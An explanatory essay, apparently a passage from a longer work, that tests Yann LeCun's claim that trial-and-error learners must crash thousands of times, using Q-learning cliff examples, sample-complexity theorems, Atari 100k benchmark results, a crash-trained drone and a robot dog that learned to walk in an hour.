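# Learning from Trial and Error and Learning from Observation: How Many Failures Does an AI System Need?

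## What does the cliff example claim?

In trial-and-error learning, which researchers call reinforcement learning, an AI system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. In learning from observation, the system learns from recordings, such as video, text or demonstrations, of events it took no part in. Developers often use both methods on the same system, in stages, and researchers disagree about how much to rely on each. The disagreement matters most for machines that move through the physical world, where a bad attempt can wreck a car or injure somebody.

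Yann LeCun has argued for years that AI systems should learn mostly by observation. LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping develop deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). He was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to build the kind of system he recommends, so he has a stake in the argument. His usual example is a car on a road beside a cliff. A human driver knows in advance that steering towards the edge ends badly. LeCun says a machine that learns only by trial and error has to go over the edge thousands of times to find that out.

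### The falls, as LeCun counts them

LeCun's numbers change between tellings. In his interview in the 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, LeCun says a human learns to drive in 15 hours without hitting anything, while the machine must "drive off cliffs 10,000 times". He attributes the 10,000 figure to "current reinforcement learning methods" in general.

He gave more detail in the January 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. He said a human driver uses intuitive physics, the everyday grasp of how objects move and fall, to predict that turning the wheel to the right will make the car veer right, leave the road and drop. The machine, he said, needs thousands of falls to learn that this is a bad idea, a few thousand more to learn how to avoid it, and a few million more to avoid it in every situation it might meet. These are separate lessons. A system can learn that falling is bad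 without learning a better action, and an action that works on a dry, gentle bend may fail on an icy one. Most of the falls in this version occur while learning the last lesson, which is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the training data contain the situations and actions that the learner will meet.

Five months later, LeCun (2022) used a bend instead of a cliff as the example in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper he posted on OpenReview. He wrote that a self-driving system "may require thousands of trials" to learn that taking a turn too fast has a bad outcome and that it should slow down to avoid skidding. This is the mildest version of the claim, because "may" is weaker than "will have to" and a trial can end safely, so thousands of trials could involve far fewer than thousands of crashes.

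LeCun doesn't support the number with an experiment in either the podcast or the position paper. The figures are illustrations, so the difference between 10,000 and "thousands" isn't meaningful.

In the podcast, LeCun says the machine that falls thousands of times is a "tabularized" learner "that doesn't have a model of the world". This qualification matters more than any of the numbers, but retellings tend to omit it. For instance, Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* extends the thousands of crashes to any AI agent that learns from text or from pure digital reinforcement learning.

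### What kind of learner falls thousands of times?

The car's state at each moment is its position, its speed, and the shape of the road ahead. The system takes an action, such as turning the wheel five degrees to the right. The world then moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. An engineer might set the reward at 1 for every second on the road and −100 for a fall. Each time the system acts and sees the result is called an interaction, whether on a real road or in a simulator. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

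Training looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give the standard objective, which written out is:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a −100 fall ten steps ahead counts as about −35 now. The formula doesn't describe the cliff, so a learner with no other source of knowledge learns about it only through r, after the car has gone over.

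A tabular learner keeps its experience in a table, with a separate entry for each pair of state and action. For example, "two metres from the edge, steering right" and "three metres from the edge, steering right" have separate entries, and a fall that changes one does not by itself change the other. A model-free learner learns by trial and error and stores only how good actions have proved, not what they lead to.

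These properties are independent. Engineers can replace the table with a neural network, which applies a lesson from one state to similar states, and the learner is still model-free. In their survey of popular methods, Dupoux and colleagues give the model-free learner a neural network instead of a table. LeCun's podcast learner has no model and can't generalize between similar states. Thousands of falls is a plausible figure for such a learner, but it does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, which was the subject of his 2018 sentence.

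According to LeCun, the human driver has a world model and this machine does not. A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next, usually given an action. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that will follow. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss both models that predict how the world will carry on by itself and models that predict the result of an intervention. Astronomers can use the first kind to forecast a planet's path. The imagined action is essential to the cliff case because the driver needs to predict how turning the steering wheel will change what happens.

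With such a forecast, the system can predict the car's fall without the car actually falling. A planning program proposes "turn right", the world model predicts a fall, and the program discards the proposal and tries another. This method, called model-predictive control, has been standard practice in control engineering for decades. In *World Models* (2026), the slides for his Brown lecture, LeCun advises fellow researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of it. But he still sees a use for trial and error. When a plan does not produce the predicted outcome, the system should use the failure to correct its world model or the component that estimates future costs. His proposal would reduce the number of falls, but not necessarily to zero.

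### Three ways to learn from recordings

LeCun expects the world model to come mostly from watching. Researchers use at least three procedures that could be called watching, and these need different data and produce different things.

In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict hidden or future parts of its data, with no human labels and no reward. For text, the trainer hides some words and the model fills them in. For video, the ideal procedure LeCun described on the Lex Fridman Podcast is to play a clip, stop it, have the machine predict what comes next, then show it what happened so that it can do better next time. In the general form described by Dupoux and colleagues, a procedure splits each piece of raw data into an input and a target, and training adjusts the model until what it computes from the input comes close to the target. The model learns how scenes unfold, but it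 doesn't learn a policy. A system trained this way on dashcam footage might correctly predict that a car leaving the road will drop, and still have no rule for steering.

Imitation learning trains a system to choose the actions that a demonstrator chose. In the simplest case, a recording pairs each camera image with the steering angle and pedal positions at that moment, and the system learns to produce the angle from the image. This gives it a policy directly, without anyone having to write a reward.

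Imitation is harder when the video has no record of the actions, and almost all video on the internet lacks one. The footage shows where the car went but not what the driver did with the wheel. Dupoux and colleagues point to methods that infer the demonstrator's goal or reward, and to methods that learn "latent" actions, which are stand-ins for the missing controls that a system infers from how one frame changes into the next. Connecting these stand-ins to a real steering wheel normally requires some footage with recorded actions.

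Dupoux and colleagues, including LeCun himself, acknowledge that systems that only observe struggle to tell correlation from causation. For example, cars in recordings slow down before sharp bends. From the recordings alone, a system may be unable to tell whether the bend or the driver slows the car, and getting this wrong would be dangerous beside a cliff.

### The teenager's 20 hours

LeCun usually compares the machine's failures with a person learning to drive. The 2018 book gives the learner 15 hours of training, but in both of his 2022 versions a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and he has kept that figure since. He was still making the comparison in April 2026, in the Brown slides, where he asks why AI can pass the bar exam but cannot learn to drive in 20 hours, and where his Level 5 car is. Level 5, the top of the industry's automation scale, means a car that drives itself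 anywhere a human could, with no human ready to take over. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a 22 November post in which he repeated the point to Elon Musk and added that developers now have "billions of hours of training data".

The addition changes the argument. On the podcast, LeCun compared the 20 hours with millions of hours of simulated practice, which is trial and error. In the November post, he compared them with training data and did not mention trials or falls. If billions of hours of data have not produced a Level 5 car, then the machines are not failing for lack of recordings. LeCun could reply that developers train on their recordings in the wrong way, and he does complain in his slides that current systems need enormous numbers of examples to imitate. But that reply concerns which method of observation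 to use and does not support learning from observation in general.

The comparison also uses different standards for the teenager and the car. After 20 hours a teenager is a beginner, whereas a Level 5 car must be able to drive on every road without help. NDTV quotes one reply with a related objection, that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers whatever anyone calls them. Another reply points out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

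### Four costs that "efficiency" runs together

That last reply is really about accounting. Researchers define sample efficiency as how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and Dupoux and colleagues call trial-and-error learning "notoriously sample-inefficient". But a driving system can run up at least four separate bills:

- interactions, the steps in which it acts and sees the result;
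- failures, the crashes or falls along the way, whose total is the failure count;
- observed data, such as hours of video, quantities of text, or demonstrations by others;
- computation, both during training and afterwards, when the system plans.

The cliff example counts failures, and more interactions need not mean more failures. If every attempt starts near the edge and ends in a fall after 30 seconds, ten thousand falls take about 83 hours of driving, only four times what the teenager needs. But a cautious learner could drive for years and crash only once.

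The teenager is a good example of saving on one bill by running up another. By LeCun's own figures, a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four. At that rate, 4,000 hours a year, a 17-year-old has about 68,000 waking hours to draw on, or 3,400 for every hour of driving practice. The teenager is very cheap in interactions and failures and very expensive in observed data. (Not all of those hours went on watching, of course. Children also crawl, climb and fall off bicycles.)

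A model-free learner does its optimising during training and afterwards simply reacts. A planner uses a world model to predict the results of many candidate actions before it takes one. Planning requires more computation before each action, but it lets the planner predict falls without having to experience them.

### What would have to be true

Taken together, the cliff and the 20 hours amount to three claims, and evidence could bear out one of them while sinking another.

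One claim in the cliff example is that learning by trial and error takes thousands of failures. Testing this requires counting the crashes and falls in actual training runs and recording what kind of learner had them. We can infer little about a neural network from a tabular learner's failures, and even less about a system with a world model.

LeCun also claims that observation lowers the number of failures a system needs. The first challenge for AI research in his position paper is getting systems to learn as much as they can without interacting with the real world, because those interactions are "expensive and dangerous". He expects observation to reduce failures a lot because a reward is a single number that arrives occasionally, whereas a video clip gives the learner a whole sequence of events to predict. The fair test is to give only one of two systems recordings to learn from beforehand,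 set both the same task, and compare their failure counts. Comparing total hours of data would again mix observation with trial and error.

The remaining claim is that people learn to drive quickly because they observed first. LeCun argues on the podcast that babies can hardly act in their first months, so they must learn most of what they know about the world by watching it. But a teenager's ability to learn quickly could also come from years of acting, from instruction, or from evolved abilities. LeCun also told Manyika that eight-month-olds in high chairs will systematically throw their toys to the ground and watch them fall, which is a form of trial and error that doesn't require the babies to fall themselves.

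## Why would a trial-and-error learner fall so many times?

A standard exercise in reinforcement learning is a walk beside a cliff, small enough that you can count the falls by hand. In the *Q-learning* section of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns in which a learner moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten cells between those corners are the cliff. Each move earns a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the learner back to the start.

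The textbook's learner is tabular and model-free, like the one LeCun described on the podcast. For each pair of cell and move it stores a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward it will collect if it makes that move now and the best moves afterwards. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, adjusts one Q-value after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

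Here s is the cell the learner was in, a is the move it made, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the cell where it ended up. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the moves available from s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate shifts towards the new result. The cliff exercise has no discounting, so γ is 1.

### Eleven falls

The learner falls if it moves right from the start or down from any of the ten cells above the cliff, so eleven pairs are fatal. Suppose α is 0.5 and every Q-value starts at 0. The first time the learner makes one of these moves, that move's Q-value drops to about −50, half the −100 penalty for falling. No safe move's Q-value ever gets that low, because the farthest cell is 14 moves from the goal, and even a wasted move there is worth −15.

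One fall is therefore enough to rank a fatal move below every safe one. A learner that always made the move with the highest Q-value would fall at most eleven times. It might well fall all eleven times, because it has lost at least a point on every move it has tried, while untried moves still have a Q-value of 0. Untried moves, including those that lead over the edge, therefore rank above tried ones.

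Eleven is a long way from LeCun's thousands. At least four things can make up the difference, and they have different remedies.

### Random moves along the edge

A learner that always makes the top-rated move can miss a better route that it has never tried. Sutton and Barto's learner therefore makes a random move 10% of the time and the top-rated move otherwise, a scheme called ε-greedy exploration. Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff, but it still falls off occasionally because some of its random moves take it over the edge.

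A random move is "down" one time in four, so each decision at the edge carries a 2.5% risk. A trip along the edge involves 11 such decisions, if we ignore detours, so the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%. After a fall the learner starts again, so each completed trip includes 0.32 falls on average. At that rate, 1,000 falls would take roughly 3,100 completed trips, and LeCun's 10,000 would take about 31,000. The learner's Q-values are correct long before then, but it still falls because its designers have it keep making random moves.

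A small change to the update removes most of these falls. SARSA, a related algorithm, replaces the best next move in the formula with the move that the learner actually makes next, random or not:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA's Q-values therefore include the penalties from the learner's own random moves. The edge route takes 13 moves, but an average of 0.32 falls, at 100 points each, lowers its average score to about −45. A detour along the top row takes 17 moves and avoids almost all the danger. In Sutton and Barto's runs, SARSA learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward during training than Q-learning did. The textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning*, on artint.info, gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where the route that would be best without random moves is dangerous for a robot that still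 makes them.

SARSA would still fall around 80 times in 3,100 trips because the start cell is next to the cliff. Engineers can also reduce falls by having the learner make fewer random moves. If 1% of moves were random instead of 10%, Q-learning on the edge route would fall fewer than 90 times in as many trips. Neither SARSA nor fewer random moves requires a world model.

### One entry at a time

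The grid has one entry for each move from each cell, but a real car can reach the same spot at different speeds, with different headings and on different surfaces. If a table distinguishes ten levels each of speed, heading and grip, there are 1,000 combinations, and the eleven fatal pairs become 11,000. A tabular learner needs a separate fall for each, and the total happens to be close to LeCun's 10,000. This estimate is too high, since a slow car pointing away from the edge is in no danger, but every detail added to the table multiplies the number of falls needed.

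A neural network can apply what it learns from one fall to thousands of similar situations, but it can also forget what it learned. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of the table. As the network improves, it falls less often, so falls make up a shrinking share of its training data. Further training then overwrites what it had learned about them. A table does not have this problem, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

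Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far to the right. The simple solution is to go right below a certain height and left above it. The network learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it ended up always moving right. When the researchers added a second network, trained on a permanent store of dangerous states to predict imminent disaster, the learner stopped falling within 14 runs.

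In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found the same forgetting in the video game Pong. They heavily penalised an agent for entering a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. It learned to stay out most of the time, but its rate of entry seemed to settle at a low level above zero. A learner can therefore repeat old falls even when generalisation spares it thousands of new ones.

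### Rare accidents

In the grid, stepping down always ends in a fall, but taking a real bend slightly too fast might be fatal only once in 1,000 tries. A driver who took the bend 3,000 times at that speed would have a 5% chance of never crashing (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So after 3,000 safe tries, the learner can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. To measure the risk to within about 10%, it would need roughly 100 crashes, which would take about 100,000 tries.

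Chance mostly increases the number of tries a learner needs. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash, 3,000 tries include three crashes on average. The number of crashes becomes large when the learner also stores what it learns in a table of separate entries, because three crashes for each of 11,000 entries add up to 33,000.

Some of these falls would happen even if the learner knew the risks perfectly, because the reward makes those risks worth taking. If each move earns −1 and a fall earns −100, a 1 in 1,000 risk of falling lowers the expected reward by 0.1, so the learner would accept it to save a single move. An engineer who wants fewer of these falls has to change the reward.

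### Mistakes made long before the fall

In the grid, the fall happens in the same step as the move that causes it. But on an icy road, a driver who brakes too late leaves the road seconds after the mistake. Basic Q-learning first lowers the Q-value of the last action before the failure, then lowers the Q-values of earlier actions on later attempts.

Suppose a skid lasts ten steps, with four possible actions at each step, none of which saves the car. The update uses the best Q-value in the next state, so the learner rates a state as hopeless only after trying all four actions in it. It has to work backwards through 40 state-action pairs, and every attempt ends in a fall, so it needs at least 40 falls before braking late begins to look bad. Methods that pass a reward back over many steps at once need fewer.

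The same delay occurs in games. Saunders and colleagues note that a Pong player's critical error can come hundreds of frames before it loses the point, and that a driver can avoid some accidents at the last moment but not others. Lipton and colleagues ran into the problem in Cart-Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. In their unsuccessful runs, the danger-predicting network warned only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. They widened the warning period to 20 moves.

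### What the mathematics guarantees

Theorists have worked out how much data a tabular learner needs in the worst case. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that the number of samples grows in proportion to

N · log(N/δ) / ( (1 − γ)³ · ε² )

N is the number of state-action pairs, ε is the largest error allowed in any Q-value, and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding that error. A sample is one observation of what follows a given action in a given state. A method that builds a model of the environment succeeds with this many samples, and on some problems no method can do substantially better. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the learner look about ten times further ahead and multiplies the number of samples required by 1,000.

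The theorem assumes a finite table, rewards between 0 and 1, and a "generative model", which is a simulator that the learner can query about any pair in any order. A real car has to drive to a situation before it can learn anything there. The theorem also counts samples, few of which have to be falls, and it requires an accurate Q-value for every pair, even if the environment is random. For the grid's 148 pairs, with γ at 0.9, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the theorem's own constants give about 420 million samples as a sufficient number. Yet eleven falls were enough to rank the fatal moves, because the grid contains no chance and avoiding the cliff takes only a rough ranking. So we can't use the bound to predict how often a car would crash. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), which determines the required number of samples to within a constant factor, describes the problem as "a highly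 idealized setting".

The same theory measures how many samples a model saves when the learner still uses a table. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number of samples ordinary Q-learning needs grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, compared with 1/(1 − γ)³ for the model-based method. At γ = 0.9, Q-learning needs about ten times as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. It needs more because the "max" in the update tends to select noisy estimates that are too high. The paper also cites a modified Q-learning algorithm that closes this gap without a model. A tenfold saving is useful, but closing the gap between the driver and the machine in LeCun's comparison would take a far bigger one.

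The worst case is much worse without a simulator. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) describes a "combination lock", which goes back at least to Koenig and Simmons in 1993. Each attempt lasts H steps, with A possible actions at each step. During the first half, only one action is right at each step, and any wrong action sends the learner to states that give no reward. If all Q-values start at zero and the learner explores by random actions, it learns nothing until it happens to find the whole combination. That takes on the order of A^(H/2) attempts, or about a million with four actions and 20 steps.

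The lock is hard because failure and ordinary movement both earn zero. The same problem can be described as a ledge ten steps long, with one safe action and three fatal ones at each step. If the learner loses 100 points for each fall, as in the cliff grid, it can rule out one fatal action per fall and needs at most 30 falls. The exponential figure applies to learners that get no information from their failures, but LeCun's falling car gets some.

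Jin and colleagues also showed that a model-free learner can avoid needing exponentially many attempts. Their version of Q-learning starts with high Q-values and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The reward it loses while learning is within a factor of about √H of the minimum possible. Beside a cliff, however, the same bonus draws the learner towards every fatal action it hasn't yet tried.

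The difficulty returns when the learner sees something like camera images instead of labelled states. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses locks of this kind to prove that, under certain technical conditions, a learner choosing from a given set of policies cannot learn efficiently even with a simulator.

### Why an untried action stays dangerous

Saunders and colleagues point out that a model-free agent with no prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. Suppose two roads have looked identical so far, but at the next bend, steering right leads over a cliff on one and onto a shortcut on the other. The agent has the same records in both cases, so it must follow the same policy. If it steers right, it goes over the cliff on one road, and if it never does, it misses the shortcut on the other.

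In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) apply this kind of reasoning to "asymptotically optimal" agents. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually does as well as anything could from the position it has reached. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it. The agent is therefore either destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person with no means of coming to harm would have lost most ordinary abilities.

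To be asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, an agent must keep trying everything forever. Suppose it tries a risky course of action 50 times and then gives it up for good. In some possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, the 51st try brings maximal reward forever. The agent does badly there because it never makes that try, so it is not asymptotically optimal. If each try carries at least some fixed chance p of destruction, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The argument assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker result for agents that reach the optimum only on average over time.

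This is a theorem about the limit, so it gives no number of falls. Its standard is also extreme, because the agent has to succeed in every computable environment. An agent with prior beliefs can decide that another try isn't worth it. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their prior probability. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 afterwards. At the outset, the uncertain action is worth trying because its expected value is 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the expected value of another try is below 0.5, so the agent does better not to try again, though it may then miss the higher reward.

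Cohen and colleagues also criticise a common assumption in the field, ergodicity, which is that a learner can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. The cliff grid has this property, because a learner that falls loses 100 points and starts again. A real car can't recover from a fall, so the thousands of falls LeCun describes would require a simulator or a very large number of cars.

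A cautious learner could decline to act in unfamiliar situations, or ask a human for help, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proposes. But *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves that declining has limits. If every situation is far from anything the learner knows, it can't safely find out where acting would help, and its losses compared with the best policy grow in proportion to time.

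### Which causes a world model removes

A world model helps prevent falls from random moves, because the planner can discard moves that it predicts will end in a fall. It also helps when there is a delay between a mistake and the fall it causes. If the model's predictions stay accurate over the whole skid, the planner can work out the consequences of braking late without repeating the accident 40 times.

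A world model does not by itself solve the problem of separate entries, because it can be a table too. A tabular model that the car builds from its own driving has no information about a fatal move until the car has made it. It would need the same eleven falls as Q-learning on the grid, and the same 11,000 with 1,000 combinations of speed, heading and grip. A representation that treats similar situations alike removes this cause of repeated falls. A model-free learner can also have such a representation, if it has some protection against forgetting.

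Outcomes still depend partly on chance even when a learner has a world model or a better representation. A better representation can reduce the number of tries needed in each situation by pooling evidence, so that three tries in each of 1,000 similar situations count as 3,000 tries of one. But this works only if the situations share the same risk. A learner that groups an icy bend with dry ones will be confident in a wrong estimate of the icy bend's risk.

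A model can predict the first fall only from something the learner already has, such as experience of smaller drops, built-in physics, or recordings of other cars going over the edge.

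## How many trials and crashes have real systems needed?

The most careful measurements of how much trial and error AI systems need come from Atari 2600 video games, where every laboratory can use the same tasks and failure harms nobody. The usual point of comparison is DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015. It learned each game separately from the screen image and the score, training on 200 million frames per game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts that at about 925 hours of play, or more than five weeks nonstop. DQN chose one action for every four frames, so it chose about 50 million actions in each game.

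### Two hours of Atari

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced a much tighter test, which researchers now call Atari 100k. The learner gets about 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games, or 111 minutes of play. The professional tester who set the human scores had about two hours to practise, so the machine and the person spend similar amounts of time with each game. Researchers rescale the results so that random play scores 0 and the tester scores 1:

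(learner's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

| System | Year | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 925 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| SimPLe | 2019 | about 2 hours | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | about 2 hours | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | about 2 hours | 2.25 | 0.92 |

SimPLe, the system from the 2019 paper, learned to predict each game's video and then practised mostly inside its own predictions, taking about 15 million simulated steps compared with 100,000 real ones. Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, and the table's figures for the first three systems are theirs, though their running text gives EfficientZero slightly different scores (1.90 and 1.16). *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF. In eight years, the amount of play needed for a DQN-like score fell by a factor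 of about 500.

A few games inflate the means. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 to the tester's 30.5, and that game alone accounts for more than a quarter of its mean. EfficientZero beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games, and BBF did so in 12. In Private Eye, BBF scored 40.5, barely more than random play, while the tester scored 69,571. The 2019 paper also chose the 26 games because existing model-free systems could solve them, which favours the machines. To check this, Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF on 29 other, harder Atari games, where it still roughly matched DQN with 500 times less data.

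Gains since then have been smaller. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed EfficientZero's successor, the system in *EfficientZero V2* (2024), as the record holder. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks side by side and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. This raised the interquartile mean score (the average after dropping the best and worst quarters of the runs) from 0.84 for ordinary BBF to 0.96, but took about eight times the computation. BBF itself reaches 1.045 when it trains four times as much on each interaction, so 0.96 is not a record.

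EfficientZero appeared two months before the podcast in which LeCun spoke of thousands of falls. It doesn't contradict him, because it has a world model and the learner he described had none. BBF is a closer test because it is model-free, although it uses a neural network and LeCun's learner used a table. BBF starts each game with no prior knowledge of it and gets about as much practice as the human tester, who also had a lifetime of seeing objects move. It scores slightly higher than the tester on the interquartile mean.

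The figures so far count interactions, and Atari 100k scores don't record how many lives a learner lost. If a learner lost one every ten seconds (a guess), it would lose about 670 lives in the benchmark's 111 minutes of play and about 333,000 in DQN's 925 hours. Losses are easier to estimate in board games. According to Ye and colleagues, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 21 million games against itself in training, so every game that wasn't a draw was a loss for one side.

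### Where EfficientZero saves its interactions

EfficientZero stores the frames, action and reward from every interaction and trains on them repeatedly. DQN did this too, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN performed much worse without it.

EfficientZero also learns a world model. One network compresses the current frames into a list of numbers that serves as the state. Another predicts the next state from that state and a possible action. Others predict the reward, the total future reward, and which actions look promising. Before each real move, a search program simulates many sequences of moves and favours the first move of those with the best predicted results.

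MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, worked this way too. When Ye and colleagues gave MuZero only two hours of play, its mean score was 0.56 and its median 0.23. They identified three reasons for the poor result and built EfficientZero by fixing each one.

MuZero's model had too little to learn from because it trained on rewards and estimates derived from them, and in many games the reward is zero for long stretches. EfficientZero adds a self-supervised side task. After each real move, the system compresses the frames that followed and adjusts the model until its predicted state comes close to the real one. This gives the model a target of at least a few hundred numbers after every move. When Ye and colleagues removed the side task, the mean score fell from 1.94 to 0.88 and the median from 1.09 to 0.34, the largest drop from any single change.

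The model also predicted the timing of rewards poorly. In Pong, it is easy to predict that a player who stays still will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame in which the opponent will score. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over the next several steps, which doesn't require knowing the exact frame. Without this change, the mean score was 1.48 and the median 0.55.

The remaining problem comes from reusing old experience. In an early recording, the rewards that follow a move depend on later moves chosen by a much worse player. EfficientZero therefore uses fewer steps of reward from older recordings, then runs a new search from where those steps end to estimate what its current policy would earn. Without this correction, its mean score was about 1.47 and its median 0.84.

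BBF gets a similar score without any search. It makes eight training updates per interaction, 32 times as many as DQN, which made one for every four interactions. A network trained this much tends to overfit its earliest experience, so BBF partly resets its network at regular intervals. It also has a side task much like EfficientZero's, and its scores dropped substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed it. BBF uses more computation to learn from less play, and needs about ten hours on half of a high-end graphics processor to learn from two hours of a game.

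Both systems thus relied heavily on self-supervised learning, the method LeCun recommends for video. But they trained on recordings of their own play, so neither needed recordings of anyone else.

### 11,500 crashes on purpose

One experiment with a real machine does reach LeCun's number. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta flew a cheap hobby drone into objects 11,500 times to collect examples of what to avoid, which recordings of human pilots rarely contain.

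The drone took off from a random spot, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point and picked another direction, repeating this until it could not recover from a collision. The researchers ran this procedure in 20 indoor environments for more than 40 hours of flight, and the drone crashed about once every 13 seconds. A hull that was cheap to replace shielded the rotors.

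The drone's accelerometer registered the moment of each impact, so a program could label the recordings. The program marked frames from early in a flight as safe and frames from just before the impact as unsafe, and discarded those in between. The researchers trained a neural network to tell the two apart. They then let the drone fly using the trained network and added the new crashes to the data.

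In flight, the network estimates whether it is safe to go straight ahead. The steering program applies the network to the whole camera image and to the left and right parts separately. If the way ahead looks safe, the drone flies forward and drifts towards the safer side. Otherwise, it stops and turns until the way ahead looks safe.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone five times in each of six places. In a narrow hallway, it flew an average of 115 metres before a collision, compared with 96 metres for people steering by the same camera. With chairs in the hallway, it flew 87 metres, compared with 69 for people. People did roughly two to three times better than the drone in the other four places. A program that steered by estimating depth from the image did worse than the crash-trained drone everywhere, especially near glass, which it tended to mistake for open space.

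The drone learned to avoid crashing after thousands of crashes, but it may not have needed that many. The researchers deliberately crashed it as often as they could, and they give no results for a drone trained on 1,000 or 5,000 crashes. The method also differs from the one LeCun criticises, because the drone learned from labelled images without maximising a reward. Its network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so even its basic vision came partly from recordings.

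### A robot dog's first hour

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, taught a four-legged robot to walk in about an hour, with no simulator and no demonstrations. The robot started on its back. Within five minutes it had rolled over, 20 minutes later it could stand, and by the end of the hour it was walking. It set its motor positions 20 times a second, so it had about 72,000 interactions in the hour, fewer than a learner gets for one game in Atari 100k.

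The robot ran Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model from stored experience and practises inside it. While the robot moved, a computer used the model to generate thousands of imagined sequences, each 16 steps long, and trained the policy on them. Sixteen steps cover less than a second of movement, so another network estimated later rewards. In the same time, a model-free algorithm called SAC learned to roll over but never to stand, and the researchers had to free the robot's legs when the legs locked together.

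The researchers also made it easier for the robot to learn within the hour. They split the reward into five parts: being upright, the positions of the hips, shoulders and knees, and walking forward. Each part counted only after the earlier ones were mostly satisfied. The robot therefore received useful feedback long before it could walk. A filter kept jerky commands from damaging the motors, and a person stepped in whenever the robot reached the end of the training area. The robot could also get up after a fall.

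After the hour, the researchers began knocking the robot over with a pole. Within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get back up quickly after hard ones.

Wu and colleagues also used Dreamer to train two robot arms to move objects between bins. One arm learned the task in eight hours, or about 58,000 interactions. The other moved only once every two seconds and took ten hours, or about 18,000 interactions. Both came close to the speed of a person operating the arm by remote control. Rainbow, a model-free improvement on DQN, learned only to pick an object up and drop it in the same bin. But on a small wheeled robot that had to find its way to a target, a model-free algorithm did about as well as Dreamer after two hours, so the advantage of a world model depends on the task.

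### Robot arms in 2026

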